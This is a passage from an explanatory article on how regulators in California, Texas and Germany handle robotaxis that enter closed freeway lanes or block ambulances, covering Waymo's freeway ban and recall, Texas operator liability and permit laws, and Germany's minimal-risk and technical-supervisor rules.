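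In November, after more Waymos had entered active construction zones, the California DMV barred the company's cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. On 19 November, it filed a recall for cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal.

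The state acted before anyone had been hurt, and its decision changed what Waymo did in all the other states. The federal recall in June had led to a fix that evidently didn't cover every case, and the company had judged the cars ready to return. An outside regulator with the power to refuse is valuable in that situation. The ban also has a drawback for emergency crews, since cars that can't use freeways spend more time on city streets, where the fire stations are.

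No regulator is known to have restricted Waymo's permit because its cars blocked ambulances, though the DMV could do so under the April rules. A patient waiting for an ambulance deserves the DMV's protection as much as workers on a closed freeway do. Construction zones may be easier to act on because a car driving through one at speed is an obvious crash risk and usually appears on video, whereas people can dispute how many seconds a blocked ambulance crew lost.

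### Texas and Germany

Texas gives its cities even less power than California does, and its limits on local regulation meant Austin couldn't adopt a fee like Chan's. But Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law since 2017, so police there had somebody to ticket long before police in California did.

For years, companies needed no special permit to run driverless cars in Texas. A law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation and a plan for dealing with first responders, and allows the state to suspend or restrict a company that endangers the public. Texas tightened its rules again in June 2026, after the Austin and Dallas cases. The state now has a power like the one California used in November, but a Texas city with a blocked ambulance still has to persuade state officials to use it, while Californian cities will be able to go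 to court themselves from 2028.

Germany's road traffic act, which has covered driverless vehicles since 2021, defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The vehicle must ensure the greatest possible safety for its passengers, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic around it. A car that blocks the only lane open to an ambulance would probably not meet that definition if it could have stopped in a free space at the kerb.

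German law also requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop safely and propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. This helps when a robotaxi needs to cross a stop line to let a fire engine past, because a person takes responsibility for breaking the rule, but the fire engine has to wait for the supervisor to answer. Germany has far fewer robotaxis than California, so its rules have been tested little in real emergencies. A blackout in Berlin would put its supervisors under the same pressure as Waymo's assistants.
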